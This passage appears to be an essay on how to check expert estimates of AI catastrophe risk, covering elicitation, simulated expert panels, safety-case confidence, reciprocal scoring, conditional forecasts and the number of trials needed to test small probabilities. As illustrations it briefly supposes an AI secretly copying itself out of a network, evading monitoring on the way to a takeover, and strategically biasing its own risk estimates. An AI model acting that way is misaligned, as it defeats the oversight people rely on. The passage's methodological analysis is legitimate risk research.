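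Dividing a risk into steps makes the reasoning easier to check, but it can discard tacit knowledge. Murray and colleagues point out that when an expert is asked whether a hostile state would get into a network, she can draw on what she has absorbed about how such attempts end. If they ask her about each route separately, they will miss the routes nobody listed. Different experts may also imagine different attacks when they estimate the separate steps, so the combined result may not describe any possible attack. Murray and colleagues therefore stop dividing a risk when good data exist on the overall result.

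They also tested one of their expert reviewers by sending him twelve probabilities, three of which they had secretly falsified along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but a reviewer who had a 50% chance of objecting to each estimate at random would catch all three one time in eight, so his reaction to the nine genuine estimates matters just as much. A reviewer can also reject a wildly wrong number without being able to tell 10% from 20%.

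A better test is to compare experts' predictions with what happens. Murray and colleagues plan to record predictions for uplift studies, experiments that measure how much better people do a task with AI than without it. They also expect one kind of ransomware attack to become much more common once AI models master a certain security test, and they think security firms would notice. If a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the damage doesn't increase, part of the model is wrong. Touzet and colleagues, a group that overlaps with Murray's, recommend that anyone who estimates AI risk this way combine structured elicitation with calibration and keep revising the estimates as evidence arrives.

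### Doubts about the experts, real and simulated

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports doubts about elicitation from a workshop with 22 experts. Murray co-wrote the paper, so the criticism comes partly from inside the field. Few people know both AI and, say, biological weapons well enough to answer the questions. Superforecasters are easier to find, but nobody knows whether they can judge how far a given AI ability would help with one step of a cyberattack. Jackson and colleagues also suspect that analysts use elicitation partly to make up for poor tests of AI systems. If so, the uncertainty remains but is harder to see, because it is now contained in an expert's opinion.

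Jackson and colleagues' most serious concern is validation. An insurer can check a flood model against records of floods, but people build models of AI catastrophe to prevent the events that would show whether the models are right. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model separately, for instance by comparing its estimate with the results of an experiment in which novice hackers use AI. They also suggest varying uncertain inputs to see how much the final figure changes, which shows which guesses matter most but not whether they are correct.

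Since experts are scarce, some researchers have tried replacing them with language models. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) ran a Delphi study with 50 experts, such as a macroeconomist and a policy analyst, all simulated with the same small OpenAI model. They tested the panel on 100 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. It was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, who may have had over six months' more information, but it gave less extreme probabilities. A cautious forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing which claims are true, for example by answering 70% every time when 70% of the claims are true. This result alone therefore doesn't show that the panel was better than the humans at telling which claims were true.

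Murray and colleagues used five simulated cybersecurity experts, whose estimates closely matched those of one group of human experts but matched another group's less well. When human experts disagree, a match with one group is only weak evidence that the simulated experts are reliable. Jackson and colleagues add that using AI systems to estimate the danger of AI systems is circular, and that more capable systems might bias their answers strategically.

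Barrett and colleagues wanted to use the probabilities in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. They examined part of a safety case that rested on seven claims, all of which had to be true. To be 95% confident in its conclusion, a developer would need 99.3% confidence in each claim, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. But some of the claims were predictions, such as that executives would take a profitable system offline within a day, and it is hard to see how anyone could justify 99.3% confidence in that. An argument in which several independent lines of evidence support one claim might require less confidence in each.

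### Questions that nobody can settle in time

Reciprocal scoring, which the 2022 tournament used for distant questions, doesn't require a known outcome. In its simplest form, two groups forecast without communicating, and each person's score depends on how close her forecast is to the other group's median. If she thinks the other group's members are careful and know roughly what she knows, her best guess at their answer is her best guess at the truth, and she has a reason to work hard on it.

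Reciprocal scoring rewards a forecaster for predicting other people's forecasts, so it gives her no reason to report her own view when she knows something they don't. If she thinks the risk is 20% but expects them to say 3%, she should write 3%, so it is sensible to collect participants' own forecasts separately. A good reciprocal score shows that a forecaster understands what informed people think, which is useful to know if she claims that her opponents haven't grasped the arguments. It can't reveal a mistake that she and her opponents share, because people who share a mistake can still predict each other's forecasts accurately.

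Conditional questions connect a distant event to an early sign. Suppose an expert gives a 30% chance that, by 2028, an AI system will secretly copy itself out of a company's network. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% if this happens and 5% if it doesn't, so her overall estimate today is 0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 5%, or 11%. In 2028 we can score her 30% forecast and see whether she changes her estimate to 25% or 5% as she said she would. If she finds an excuse not to, her stated reasons were probably not her real ones. But nothing that happens in 2028 will show whether 25% was accurate.

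Her numbers also imply that the sign would appear in 68% of the worlds that end in catastrophe and 25% of the others, so she is treating it as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.7. A sceptic who doesn't know how to argue with "11%" may have a definite opinion about whether a harmless system would do such a thing one time in four. People may also be better at this kind of judgement. Tentori, Chater and Crupi (2016), in *Judging the Probability of Hypotheses Versus the Impact of Evidence*, found that people given the same material judged how much a piece of evidence supported a hypothesis more accurately, and more consistently over time, than they judged how probable the hypothesis then was. Interviewers could therefore learn more by asking AI researchers how strongly a given incident points towards danger than by asking for another p(doom).

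Conditional questions about policies need more care. An expert might give a higher risk of catastrophe if governments halt AI development than if they don't, simply because governments are more likely to act when things already look bad. Her answer wouldn't imply that she thinks a halt would cause a catastrophe.

Bets make people pay for careless claims, and they work well for events such as the Mathematical Olympiad. In a bet on extinction, the worried person has to be paid first, because she couldn't collect after winning. Suppose a sceptic gives her 100 dollars now, and she promises to repay 200 in ten years if humanity is still around. This is a loan at 7.2% a year. If her bank lends at 5%, she would owe it only 163 dollars, and she wouldn't have to repay the bank after an extinction either. She should therefore refuse the bet and borrow from the bank, however likely she thinks extinction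 is. The sceptic can't infer from her refusal how worried she is, and she may accept only because bad credit prevents her from borrowing at a lower rate.

### Turning a hunch into a test

Cognitive task analysis, the interview method that uncovered the neonatal nurses' cues, is another way to make a judgement checkable. The expert recounts one real incident in order, and at each point the interviewer asks what she noticed, what she expected next, what a beginner would have missed and what would have changed her mind.

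Suppose an AI researcher felt that a training run had gone wrong several days before anyone could show it. At first she says only that the model "felt evasive". When asked about particular moments, she recalls that its explanations got shorter while its test scores kept rising. A colleague then checks the records of 40 past runs for this pattern, without knowing how they ended. He finds it in 12 of the 15 runs that went wrong (80%) and 5 of the 25 that didn't (20%). The cue therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 4, and people who lack her experience can now use it. He should still test it on new runs, preferably at another company, because a pattern found in hindsight may be a coincidence.

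This works even if she has misreported her own thinking, as people often do, because a cue she never used may still predict failures. If the cue doesn't predict them, her hunches may still be good for reasons she and the interviewer haven't yet found. To learn whether she relies on the cue, the interviewer can show her made-up cases that differ only in that respect and see whether her answers change, much as Goldberg modelled clinicians from their own answers.

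The colleague can test this cue because companies have many runs with known outcomes. He could also count how often today's systems show the signs that make a researcher fear a takeover, but he would have no takeovers to compare them with.

### Fifty-nine trials

Suppose someone claims that an event has a 5% chance of happening on each trial, and a sceptic thinks this is too high. If the claim is right, the chance of seeing no event in $n$ independent trials is $0.95^n$. Scientists usually reject a hypothesis if the observed result would have had less than a 5% chance under it. The chance of seeing no event is 5.1% after 58 trials and 4.8% after 59, so the sceptic would need 59 trials without an event to reject the claim. She would need 299 for an event rate of 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. A developer who wanted to support 99.3% confidence in one part of a safety case by testing alone would need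 427 trials without a failure.

A forecast of human extinction can be tested only once. If humanity reaches 2100 safely, someone who put the risk at 5% will have given that outcome a 95% chance, and someone who put it at 0.1% will have given it a 99.9% chance. The likelihood ratio is 1.05, which would hardly change anyone's mind. Counting each year as a trial doesn't help much. Fifty-nine years without extinction would refute someone who put the risk at 5% in every year, but the AI systems of 2085 will have little in common with today's, so the years aren't repetitions of the same trial.

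An analyst could instead collect 59 unrelated claims to which one expert gave a 5% probability. If none comes true, the expert's 5% forecasts are generally too high. But hardly anyone has made that many such forecasts about AI, and even for an expert who has, the forecast about extinction might be an exception.

A small probability is easier to examine when it is the product of larger ones. If a takeover required four steps, and each had a 47% chance given the ones before it, the total probability would be about 5%. The first two steps might be that a system tries to copy itself and that it gets past the monitoring. Testers could try these dozens of times in a sealed environment, which is enough to distinguish 47% from 10% easily. They could not test the last step, in which the copies take power from everyone.
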